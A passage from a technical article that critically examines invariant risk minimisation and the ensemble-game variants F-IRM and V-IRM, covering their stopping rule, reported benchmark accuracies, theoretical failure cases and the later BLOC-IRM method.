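The average oscillates indefinitely while the two classifiers drift apart, and by the second round they have opposite signs, as in the plots. But the ensemble predicts by colour throughout, so its training accuracy would stay at 85%. Adding shape does not change this. Shape contributes a score of only 1.10 in either environment, less than colour does at 80% or 90%, so an ensemble fully optimised for either environment would still follow colour whenever the two disagree.

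The dip to 75%, the state that makes the method look successful, must therefore come from how the networks are trained, not from the game itself. The most likely cause is overshooting, where environment 1's steps carry the ensemble well past the point that is best for that environment. The optimiser, Adam, makes overshooting easier because it rescales gradients, so its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. The 88% at the top of the cycle is above the 85% that colour allows, so the networks had probably memorised some of the flipped labels.

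### Stopping in the low-accuracy state

Training runs for at least as many steps as the training set size divided by the batch size, so that the oscillation has time to become regular. With 60,000 images and batches of 256, this minimum is 234 steps, or about 117 for each classifier in F-IRM. After that, training stops when the ensemble's training accuracy falls below a threshold, which Ahuja and colleagues chose by looking at the plot of accuracy.

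They set the threshold to stop training in the lower-accuracy state because the ensemble correlates less with colour in that state. They also ran V-IRM for many more steps on one dataset and found that the oscillation persisted. They find this reassuring because it means the state that does not exploit the spurious feature keeps coming back.

The persistent oscillation is a problem for the theory, however. At an equilibrium no environment can gain by changing its classifier, and the cycle continues because the environments do gain. By Ahuja and colleagues' own explanation, environment 2 lowers its loss at the next step by using colour again. Environment 1 would also gain from using some colour, since its best odds are 4 to 1 rather than even. An ensemble that ignores colour while its classifiers still receive it as input is therefore not an equilibrium for either player. In F-IRM the classifiers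 always receive colour, and with unrestricted classifiers the game on the full image has no equilibrium. In V-IRM an equilibrium could exist on a Φ that discards colour, but nobody has shown that the stopped models had such a Φ.

Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to the models behind the 2020 accuracies. The experimenters selected these models from an oscillating training run, so only the models' behaviour can show whether they are invariant.

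There is a better argument for the stopping rule than the one Ahuja and colleagues make. If a feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment, the classifiers should not push its weight in opposite directions, so a feature whose weight keeps oscillating is probably one whose relationship to the label varies. Stopping at the low point of the oscillation would then remove that feature and keep the others. But the rule uses only training accuracy, which also falls if the ensemble stops using shape, or if it overshoots and uses colour in reverse. A run with either fault could still meet the threshold. The rule also requires knowing in advance that the more accurate state is the wrong one.

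Researchers commonly use outside knowledge to select models on this benchmark. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings of their IRM network by its performance on the test set, which uses forbidden information more directly than a threshold on training accuracy does. The selection method can matter more than the training method. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) trained its proposed method on digits whose colour was misleading 5% of the time and tested it on digits whose colour was misleading 95% of the time. Accuracy was 69.1% when the model was selected using the test environment and 21.4% when it was selected using the training data.

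### The 2020 results

The other three datasets follow the design of Coloured MNIST. They have the same share of flipped labels, and the spurious feature is misleading in the same shares of images (20% and 10% in training, 90% at test). In Coloured Desprites, the task is to classify a coloured shape as a circle or a square. Structured Noise Fashion MNIST uses uncoloured clothing pictures with a small square of noise in the top left or bottom right corner, depending on the label.

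The table gives the mean test accuracy over ten runs and its standard deviation, in per cent, with the mean training accuracy in brackets. The reference network is trained with ERM on images without the spurious feature.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion MNIST | Coloured Desprites | Structured Noise Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 ± 0.7 (84.9) | 22.5 ± 0.7 (83.2) | 10.0 ± 0.1 (85.0) | 20.1 ± 8.1 (83.5) |
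| IRM | 62.8 ± 9.6 (59.3) | 55.3 ± 12.4 (75.0) | 51.8 ± 6.0 (52.7) | 63.9 ± 11.0 (52.6) |
| F-IRM | 59.9 ± 2.7 (63.4) | 69.3 ± 5.8 (62.3) | 48.6 ± 3.1 (53.4) | 62.0 ± 2.0 (51.5) |
| V-IRM | 49.1 ± 3.4 (64.0) | 70.2 ± 1.5 (69.0) | 50.0 ± 0.2 (56.3) | 61.5 ± 0.5 (47.7) |
| Reference without the spurious feature | 71.4 ± 0.7 (71.8) | 74.7 ± 0.5 (74.8) | 67.0 ± 0.7 (67.7) | 74.7 ± 0.5 (74.8) |
| Best possible without it | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

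Both versions of the game were far more accurate than ERM in the test environment on every dataset. Another baseline, which minimises the larger of the two training environments' losses, did little better than ERM (between 10% and 29% accuracy), because colour is the best single predictor of the label in both training environments. In the table for Desprites, the rows for ERM trained on a single environment match those for Coloured Fashion MNIST to the last digit, which looks like a copying error and suggests some caution about the source.

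The results do not follow the theory. F-IRM beats V-IRM by 11 points on Coloured MNIST, even though F-IRM has no equilibrium there and V-IRM could have one.

### Avoiding colour and learning shape

A test accuracy well above 10% shows that a model no longer follows colour, but not that it has learned shape, since random guessing gives 50%. This is clearest on Desprites, where both games stay at about 50% while the reference network reaches 67%. V-IRM's standard deviation of 0.2 there does not show that it is reliable, since a model that had learned nothing could be just as consistent.

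One can separate the two questions with the published figures. In all the environments, an image whose colour matches its label comes from the same distribution, and so does one whose colour contradicts it. Only the proportions differ. If a model is right on a share *a* of the matching images and a share *b* of the contradicting ones, and the two training environments are of equal size, then

> training accuracy = 0.85a + 0.15b
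>
> test accuracy = 0.10a + 0.90b

Solving these two equations for *a* and *b* gives the following percentages, assuming the model is as accurate on new images as on training images of the same kind. The small gap between training and test accuracy for the reference networks supports this assumption. In the last column, "colour" means the position of the noise.

| Method (*a* / *b*) | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion MNIST | Coloured Desprites | Structured Noise Fashion MNIST |
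|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100 / 1 | 95 / 14 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 12 |
| IRM | 59 / 63 | 79 / 53 | 53 / 52 | 50 / 65 |
| F-IRM | 64 / 59 | 61 / 70 | 54 / 48 | 49 / 63 |
| V-IRM | 67 / 47 | 69 / 70 | 58 / 49 | 45 / 63 |

A model that ignores colour has the same accuracy in both cases, and one that also uses shape as well as possible reaches 75% in both. The game's best result is V-IRM on Coloured Fashion MNIST, which comes close to this with 69% and 70%. F-IRM on Coloured MNIST nearly ignores colour but has learned shape much less well than the reference network. V-IRM on the same task still relies on colour, and its two accuracies differ by 20 points.

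In the structured-noise task, both games are more accurate when the noise contradicts the label, because they have learned to use it in reverse. One would expect this if training overshoots and the stopping rule then selects the lowest accuracies. F-IRM does the same on Coloured Fashion MNIST. This mistake raises the test score because the test environment reverses the correlation. If the position of the noise were unrelated to the label, F-IRM would score about 56% on the structured-noise task instead of 62%, and V-IRM about 54%. The IRM baseline has the same fault here, so testing on a single reversed environment inflates its score too.

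These percentages are averages over ten runs, so runs that use colour in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Equal accuracy also does not prove that a predictor is invariant in the IRM sense, which also requires the predicted probabilities to be the best available in each environment. Ahuja and colleagues could have tested invariance directly by freezing Φ at the end of a run, training a new classifier on it for each environment, and checking whether any of them lowered the loss.

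### The comparison with IRM

The paper's abstract reports "similar or better" accuracy for the game than for IRM, with much lower variance. The better of the game's two versions has a mean accuracy 15 points higher than IRM's on Coloured Fashion MNIST and slightly lower on the other three datasets. The game's standard deviations are lower on all four, but the IRM figures come from a rerun by Ahuja and colleagues. On Coloured MNIST, the rerun gave 62.8 ± 9.6, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9 ± 2.5, and their standard deviation is no larger than F-IRM's.

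Ahuja and colleagues changed how IRM was trained when they reran it. According to *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related method, the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials and used batches of 25,000 images for 501 passes through the data. The rerun kept the network width and essentially the same learning rate and penalty weight, but used batches of 256 for 500 steps, only about two passes through 60,000 images. Settings tuned for large batches may well give erratic results with small ones, so the game's lower variance could partly reflect poor tuning of IRM. However, Ahuja and colleagues ran IRM with and without a rescaling of the loss and reported the better result.

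### Reruns and recent comparisons

Independent confirmation of these figures is hard to find. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reprints the 2020 paper's results for F-IRM and V-IRM on Coloured MNIST and Coloured Fashion MNIST, with every mean and standard deviation matching to two decimal places. Zhang and colleagues reran the game on Coloured MNIST in a study of batch size and obtained between 65% and 68%, but their paper shares an author, Kush Varshney, with the 2020 paper.

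*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* also contains a new experiment on the game, with discouraging results. The experiment extends the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The noise in Y is set to zero, so Y is an exact copy of X₁, which has variance 1. Only the noise in X₂ varies, with levels of 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 in the test environment. Each environment has 1,000 samples. The test mean squared errors over ten runs were as follows.

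| Method | Model sees X₁ and X₂ directly | Model sees a linear mixture | Model sees a nonlinear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 221 ± 230 |
| IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 150 ± 105 |
| F-IRM | 1.03 | 1.08 | 197 ± 151 |
| V-IRM | 1.07 | 1.05 | 170 ± 126 |

The first column should be easy for the game, because the rule Y = X₁ has no error in either environment and any pair of classifiers that averages to this rule is an equilibrium. ERM finds the rule. Yet both games have an error of about 1 in training and at test, the same as always predicting the mean of Y. The failure must therefore come from the training procedure, the stopping rule or the way the game was set up as a baseline, not from the theorem or a lack of equilibria. In the first two columns, the paper's proposed method does no better than the games, with test errors of 1.00 and 1.01, but it does much better in the third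 (28). There, the spread between runs is too large to rank the games against ERM or IRM.

Recent papers on the same benchmark tend to leave out the game. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, compare several variants of IRM on Coloured MNIST. They report test accuracies of 66.8% for IRM itself, 69.8% and 70.5% for two later variants, and 72.3% for their own method, which learns what colour correlations to train on. They cite the 2020 game paper, but as the source of a different method. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, also omit the game from their baselines. They use a much larger pretrained network and report an average accuracy of 65.1% for IRM and up to 69.7% for their own method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports 64.7% for IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST and 74.3%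 on Coloured Fashion MNIST.

These experiments differ in network, batch size and model selection, so their results do not rank the methods exactly. But ordinary IRM now scores higher on both tasks than the game did in 2020. The game had its clearest advantage over IRM on Coloured Fashion MNIST, where IRM's recent score is 19 points higher than the 55.3% that the game beat.

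## Environments that admit the wrong invariant predictor

By Theorem 1, an ensemble game that reached an equilibrium would still share IRM's main weakness. A predictor can be invariant across the training environments and still rely on a feature whose relation to the label changes in other environments.

### More spurious features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse the problem with a simple model of the data. The label y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, two groups of features follow Gaussian distributions:

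> invariant features:  z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)
>
> environmental features:  z_e ~ N(y·μₑ, σₑ²·I)

Each feature is noise around a mean whose sign depends on the label. The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ are specific to each one, so the environmental features are spurious. The learner receives an input x = f(z_c, z_e), where f loses no information. It has unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure comes from the objective and not from a shortage of examples.

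Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of environmental features. When f and Φ are linear, the outcome depends on which is larger.

- If E > d_e, then under mild conditions every non-trivial predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower loss than the best predictor based on the invariant features alone.

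A small example of the second case has two environmental features, each with variance 1, and two training environments in which both labels are equally common.

| | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1.5y | 0.5y | 2y |
| Training environment 2 | 0.5y | 1.5y | 2y |

Neither feature is stable by itself. The log-odds of the label given the first feature are 3 times the feature's value in environment 1 and equal to its value in environment 2. But the sum of the two features has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so the log-odds given the sum are always twice the sum. A representation that keeps only the sum therefore has one classifier that is optimal in every training environment.

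Suppose we add an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. This feature predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the sum. IRM would select the sum over the invariant feature, and the two together (96%) over either alone. In a new environment where the environmental features have means −1.5y and −0.5y, accuracy falls to 8% for the sum and 28% for the combination.

The general construction requires a direction p for which p·μₑ equals σₑ²μ̃, with the same number μ̃ in every environment. The best coefficient on the feature p·z_e is then 2μ̃ everywhere. This condition gives one linear equation per environment and has one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution remains when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show when this feature alone gives a lower error rate than all the invariant features together. If p has length 1 and the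 classes are not too unbalanced, its error rate is lower in every environment where σₑμ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. In the example, these two quantities are 1.41 and 1.

A third training environment with means y and 0 would rule out the sum, because its best coefficient there is 1 instead of 2, and no other weighted sum would take its place. A third environment with means y and y would not rule it out, because the sum would still have mean 2y. So there must be enough environments, and they must differ in the right directions.

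This requirement is weaker than the one in the original guarantee. With five invariant and five environmental features, six environments are enough, whereas the count given by Arjovsky and colleagues is eight. They call their count pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that requiring optimality within a larger family of classifiers should rule out more wrong predictors with fewer environments.

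A larger family of classifiers would not help in the Gaussian example, because the log-odds given the sum are exactly linear and the linear classifier is therefore already optimal. The ensemble game therefore fails too, even with unrestricted classifiers, since any coefficients on the sum that average to 2 form an equilibrium. Coloured MNIST avoids the problem because it has one spurious feature, colour, and two environments. Photographs of cows and camels differ in background, lighting, camera and many other features, and few datasets include an environment for each of these features.

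### A near-solution when the features are nonlinear

The nonlinear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues concerns a different objective. It applies to the penalised form of IRM, not to the constrained problem that the game reproduces:

> minimise over Φ and β:  average over e of [ Rᵉ(β∘Φ) + λ·‖∇_β Rᵉ(β∘Φ)‖² ]

Here β is a linear classifier, and the penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to β. IRMv1 is the version in which β is a fixed scalar.

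The proof constructs a misleading representation, Φ, by drawing a large ball around each cluster of environmental features in the training data. Φ passes on only the invariant features for inputs inside a ball, but all the features for inputs outside, where the classifier gives the environmental features the weights that ERM would choose. Since nearly all the training data lie inside the balls, the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. With 100 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius about 14, at most about four training inputs in a million fall outside.

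If a new environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly all its inputs lie outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the new environment also reverses the correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction that shrinks as the distance from the training means grows.

This predictor does not satisfy the IRM constraint exactly. On the rare inputs outside the balls, each environment could still lower its loss by choosing different weights, so its classifiers would not be an equilibrium in the ensemble game. But the gain would be tiny, and a training run that stops when further improvement is negligible would stop here just as it would at a true equilibrium. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training tends to find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments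 that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie.

### Several invariant predictors, and the wrong one wins

Even when the training environments identify exactly the predictors that are invariant everywhere, choosing among them by training loss can go wrong. Kamath and colleagues show this with two features, X₁ and X₂, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. X₁ takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other two values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The label is 1 or −1, and its average given both features is

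> 0.3·(X₁ + X₂) + g(X₁, X₂)

The correction g averages to zero given either X₁ or X₂ alone, so in every environment the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ and 0.3·X₂ given X₂. Both rules are therefore invariant predictors, but no invariant predictor can use both features, because g varies with θ.

The rules differ in how often their inputs are informative. When X₂ is 0, the second rule predicts 0, which is no better than ignoring the input. If the loss is half the squared error, the first rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. The table compares the rules in two possible training environments and a new one.

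| Environment | X₂ is not 0 | Loss using X₁ | Loss using X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, θ = −0.15 | 97% | 0.470 | 0.457 |
| Training, θ = −0.05 | 77% | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| New, θ = 0.30 | 7% | 0.470 | 0.497 |

IRM picks X₂, which is the wrong choice for doing well in the worst environment. Adding environments does not help as long as the average θ in training is below zero. However, the second rule's loss never exceeds 0.5, which is the loss from always predicting 0. In the Gaussian example, the chosen predictor was wrong far more often than a coin toss would be.

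The unrestricted game has the same problem, because both rules are equilibria and total training loss determines which one is chosen. A stricter condition, requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment, would select X₁ here. But no predictor can meet that condition when label frequencies differ between environments.

### Failures that come from the scalar classifier

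Kamath and colleagues also describe failures of IRMv1 that have a different cause. They reduce Coloured MNIST to two bits, digit and colour, each equal to the label except for random flips. If the digit is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, the digit becomes the better feature, so the task should be easier than the usual one.

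Let a be the prediction when digit and colour both indicate label 1, and b the prediction when the digit indicates 1 and the colour −1, with opposite signs for the two mirror-image cases. If β is the share of misleading colours, the scalar check in IRMv1 (that no rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss) becomes, under squared error,

> (0.9 − 0.8β)·a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·b² = (0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b

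Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them, and adding more environments excludes no solutions. The four solutions are (0, 0), which ignores the input; (0.8, 0.8), which uses only the digit; and (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), which use both features. Of these, (0.956, 0.294) has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 with a very large penalty selects it. The table gives the losses, again as half the squared error.

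| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chosen under the scalar check | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The method meant to remove colour therefore relies on it more than ERM does. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these proportions, the effect was weaker. Over 100 runs with random settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

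The third solution would not be invariant if the classifier were unrestricted. Such a classifier could assign a new prediction to each combination of digit and colour, and the best values for (a, b) are (0.946, 0.385) in the first environment and (0.929, 0.5) in the second. Because these differ, the game with unrestricted classifiers has no equilibrium on this representation. The only invariant predictors left are the one that uses the digit and the one that ignores the input.

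The third solution returns if the per-environment classifiers are linear. Suppose Φ outputs this solution as a single number and each environment can only multiply it. Any multipliers that average to 1 are then an equilibrium, because neither environment can gain by changing its multiplier exactly when the scalar check is satisfied. Giving Φ more outputs does not help, because Kamath and colleagues prove that, with an unrestricted Φ, linear classifiers on any number of features admit the same predictors as a single scalar does. A game with a flexible representation and linear classifiers on top therefore has the same two-bit failures. The classifiers in the 2020 image experiments had hidden layers and were closer to unrestricted classifiers.

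### How two environments can be enough

For the two-bit task, any two environments that differ in the reliability of colour are enough to identify every invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues extend this to families of environments described by a parameter such as β. They assume that the inputs and labels take finitely many values and that the probability of each combination is an analytic function of the parameter (roughly, a function whose behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere). Almost any two environments are then enough if classifiers are unrestricted, but their proof for scalar classifiers needs infinitely many. Continuity alone is not enough, as they show with a continuous family in which training on every parameter value between 0 and 1/4 does not determine which predictors are invariant beyond 1/4.

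The Gaussian model is also smooth, but it needs more than d_e environments because it allows infinitely many representations. With finitely many inputs, a representation matters only through which inputs it groups together, so there are finitely many to consider, and a wrong one can pass only by an unlikely coincidence. With continuous features, there are infinitely many weighted sums, and one can choose the weights after seeing the environments. The equal-weight sum passes for the pair in the example above, and a different sum would pass for another pair.

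### Finite samples

All these results assume the learner knows each environment's exact distribution. A finite sample adds noise to every correlation, and Kamath and colleagues point out that the set of exactly invariant predictors is then very likely to be empty.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the effect of sampling error by slightly changing three two-bit environments. The digit should disagree with the label 25% of the time in all three, but a finite sample might give 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. With these values and similar small errors in colour, only the predictor that ignores the input passes the exact scalar check. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty tolerates such errors, but on a fixed sample a very large penalty probably also pushes it towards the predictor that ignores the input. The penalty should therefore grow only as the sample grows. Kamath and colleagues cite *Empirical or Invariant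 Risk Minimization?* (2020) for a version that allows a small violation of the constraint and for bounds on how many samples it needs.

The ensemble game as defined has no such tolerance. Suppose Φ passes on only the digit, and the digit mispredicts the label in 24.5% of one environment's samples and 25.5% of the other's. Under squared error, the best coefficients are 0.51 and 0.49. With full best responses, the average would alternate between these values, as it does for colour. Oscillation therefore does not by itself identify a spurious feature, because a perfectly stable feature also oscillates on finite data, though much less.

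Very flexible classifiers have the opposite problem. If no image appears twice, a network that memorises every training label is optimal on every environment's sample and so counts as an equilibrium, however it classifies new images.

### Labels fully determined by the invariant features

The method can also fail when the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features fully informative in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that most datasets labelled by people have this property, since someone who can see the cow in an image does not need the pasture to label it.

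Coloured MNIST is an exception because colour is based on the labels after they are randomly flipped, so it carries information about them that the digit lacks. According to Ahuja and colleagues, IRM does much better than ERM on this dataset, but fails just as ERM does on a version without noisy labels. All published successes of the ensemble game come from datasets with the same artificial noise.

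Their simplest example has two binary features. The label equals the first feature, and the second usually agrees with the first, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a linear classifier with weight 1 on the first feature and 0.9 on the second, which predicts label 1 when the score is at least 0.95, half the sum of the weights. It classifies all four combinations of the features correctly, so it minimises the error rate in every training environment, and would do so even if there were infinitely many. But if a new environment contains an example where the first feature is 0 and the second is 2, the score is 1.8 and the classifier wrongly predicts label 1.

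In linear classification, success depends on the range of feature values seen in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM can succeed if the invariant features are bounded and clearly separated by class, and new environments contain only combinations of feature values that occurred in training. If only the invariant features stay within their training range, both methods fail. If the invariant features can also leave that range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. Linear regression doesn't have this restriction, because a line fitted on one range determines the values everywhere.

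Their remedy draws on the information bottleneck principle, which keeps only the information about the input that the prediction requires. Among the invariant predictors with a low enough training loss, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In the two-feature example, if the features agree 90% of the time, both together have an entropy of 1.47 bits and the first alone has 1 bit. The first feature alone predicts as perfectly in training as both together, so the method drops the second. The practical version adds the variance of the predictions to IRMv1, because a small variance limits the entropy.

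Compression cannot replace the invariance constraint. If predicting the label requires two invariant features, but a single spurious feature predicts it better in training, compression alone favours the spurious one. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under specific assumptions, combining compression with the constraint works for fully informative invariant features in linear classification and for partially informative ones in linear regression. The regression result requires more than 2d environments, where d is the number of inputs.

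Their results on synthetic linear data are less clear. The table shows test error rates on two classification tasks, where "bottleneck" means the entropy term.

| Method | Fully informative, 3 environments | Fully informative, 6 environments | Partially informative, 3 environments | Partially informative, 6 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
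| IRM | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

On the partially informative task, doubling the number of environments took IRM from useless to the best of the four methods. On the fully informative task, doubling them did not help IRM and made the combined method much worse. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the combined method's weak results on another dataset to tuning, which may also explain its results here.

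In the ensemble game, the entropy term would have to enter through the choice of representation, because adding it to the environments' losses would break the equivalence, as the small weight penalty did in the two-feature regression example.

### Tests on text in 2026

Two recent studies test IRM on text with very different kinds of variation between environments. Neither tests the ensemble game, but both are relevant to the constraint it shares with IRM.

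In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in three datasets: book reviews (helpful or not), news articles (four topics) and film descriptions (thriller or romance). They used a frozen language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained linear classifiers on those numbers with ERM and IRMv1. In the first type of shortcut, an inserted irrelevant word, such as "moon" or "sun", encoded the label. In the second, the inserted word encoded a hidden variable that also influenced the label. In the third, biased selection of examples made a property such as text length correlate with the label.

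In the first and third cases, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test environment. In the second case, the word failed to match the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and IRMv1 second.

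| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word copies the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Word copies a hidden variable | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Biased selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRMv1 gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points at test and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. To see how much variation it needs, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the average strength of the shortcut fixed and widened the gap between the two environments. With no gap, the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, so IRMv1 can't detect it and behaves like ERM. They report that even a small gap often helped and that test accuracy tended to rise as the gap grew.

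These conditions are favourable because there is one known shortcut and the two environments were built to reveal it. The choice of penalty weight also relied on accuracy under the reversed shortcut, information a real user would not have. The results for the hidden variable need checking, because the paper's tuning table, also labelled as test accuracy, shows ERM ahead of IRMv1 in all twelve hidden-variable settings.

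In the tuning table, label noise also changes which method does better on news articles with a word that copies the label. Without added noise, IRMv1 with the chosen penalty weight scored 73.3% and ERM scored 80.7%. With 25% noise, IRMv1 scored 80.5% and ERM 30.9%. This fits the argument about fully informative features, although IRMv1 still beat ERM without added noise in the other two datasets.

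Grunenwald and colleagues then tested shortcuts that are harder to separate from the content. In short biographies, the person's gender matched the typical gender of their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never at test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, below chance. In film reviews, the names of two actors signalled positive or negative sentiment. With a strong penalty, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points instead of 18.6. Part of this improvement came from overcorrection, because accuracy on positive reviews was 5.1 points higher when the name was misleading. The classifiers trained by the games in the 2020 image experiments had also learned to use a spurious feature in reverse.

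Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study a shortcut that comes from combining data sources. One source might contain many notes that mention drug abuse because of how a hospital selected them, and a model can learn to predict the label from the source instead of the note's content. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and at test the ratio was reversed. They tuned each method's settings with 16 random trials, then ran it five times. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and source.

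| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

IRM barely improved on ERM. Downsampling, which discards examples until the label is equally common in both sources, did better on all three datasets.

A likely explanation is the difference in base rates between the two sources. If the sources serve as the environments, as the toolkit's design implies, 80% of the labels are positive in the first environment and 20% in the second. A representation that ignores the source then has no classifier that is best in both environments, because the same ambiguous note is more likely to be positive in the first. A representation that reveals the source does have one, since a single classifier can use the source to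 apply the right base rate. The shortcut therefore satisfies the constraint, while the predictor that Tan and colleagues are looking for does not. By Theorem 1, the same would hold for an ensemble game with one classifier per source.

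## One shared predictor in place of the ensemble

Three years after the ensemble game appeared, Zhang and colleagues objected that it produces a separate predictor for each training environment, although IRM was meant to produce a single one. They also asked whether the game can learn an invariant predictor at all. Their alternative, BLOC-IRM (bi-level optimisation with consensus), forces the per-environment classifiers to be equal.

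Theorem 1 answers the objection if training reaches an equilibrium, because the average of the classifiers is then itself a single invariant predictor. In the earlier example with only the causal feature X₁, the coefficients 3 and −1 are an equilibrium, and anyone who wants a single predictor can keep just their average, 1. Ahuja and colleagues also note that an invariant classifier can always be split into identical copies of itself. Requiring the classifiers to agree therefore excludes no invariant predictor, but it is unnecessary at an equilibrium.

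With neural networks, using the ensemble average as the predictor usually means storing and running every environment's network. This is a practical reason to prefer a single predictor, but it doesn't affect invariance.

The objection is stronger when training stops short of equilibrium, as it did for the 2020 image models, because disagreement between the classifiers is then hard to interpret. The classifiers may differ harmlessly, like 3 and −1, or they may differ because training in different environments is still pushing a spurious coefficient in opposite directions. Forcing them to agree does not solve this, since ERM also gives every environment the same predictor.

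### How BLOC-IRM works

For a given representation Φ, BLOC-IRM defines its classifier in two steps:

> wₑ ∈ argmin over v of Rᵉ(v∘Φ), for every training environment e
>
> w* = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) / m

Each environment has its own auxiliary classifier, and the average of their trained weights becomes the shared classifier w*. The second line projects the trained classifiers onto the closest set of identical classifiers, measured by squared distance. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) says the advantage of this constraint is that a simple average solves the projection exactly.

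Zhang and colleagues present this as a reinterpretation of the game, but it drops the condition on which Theorem 1 depends. In the game, wₑ minimises the loss of the ensemble. Here it minimises its own loss, so w* is an average of separately trained classifiers, the approach that failed in the two-feature example. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on Coloured MNIST, where each environment's loss still had a large gradient at the shared classifier. They therefore added a penalty on these gradients:

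> minimise over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w*∘Φ) + γ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w*∘Φ)‖² ]

IRMv1 penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to one fixed multiplier, whereas this penalty covers every weight of a classifier that is also being trained. Zhang and colleagues call the same penalty IRMv0 when applied to one ordinary classifier, without the auxiliary ones.

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Every environment starts from the same classifier and takes K gradient steps on its own data, with Φ fixed. All the experiments use K = 1.
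2. The average of the resulting weights replaces every environment's classifier.
3. Φ takes one gradient step to lower the losses plus the penalty. The calculation includes the effect that a change in Φ would have had on the classifiers' steps, which V-IRM ignores.

With K = 1, the first two steps amount to a step of ERM on the shared classifier. If every environment's classifier starts at w and uses the step size η, their average moves to w minus η times the average gradient. The equivalence is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate on the coloured digits and clothing, where each classifier has its own Adam optimiser, which rescales its gradients separately. In both cases, the auxiliary classifiers exist only briefly within a round, and most of the pressure towards invariance has to come from the penalty.

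### One step with and without forced agreement

In the two-feature example, the best coefficient for the spurious feature X₂ is 0.9 in the first environment and −0.4 in the second. Suppose Φ passes X₂ on unchanged, both classifiers start at 0.25, and the step size is 0.1.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BLOC-IRM, after the separate steps | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
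| BLOC-IRM, after the projection | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
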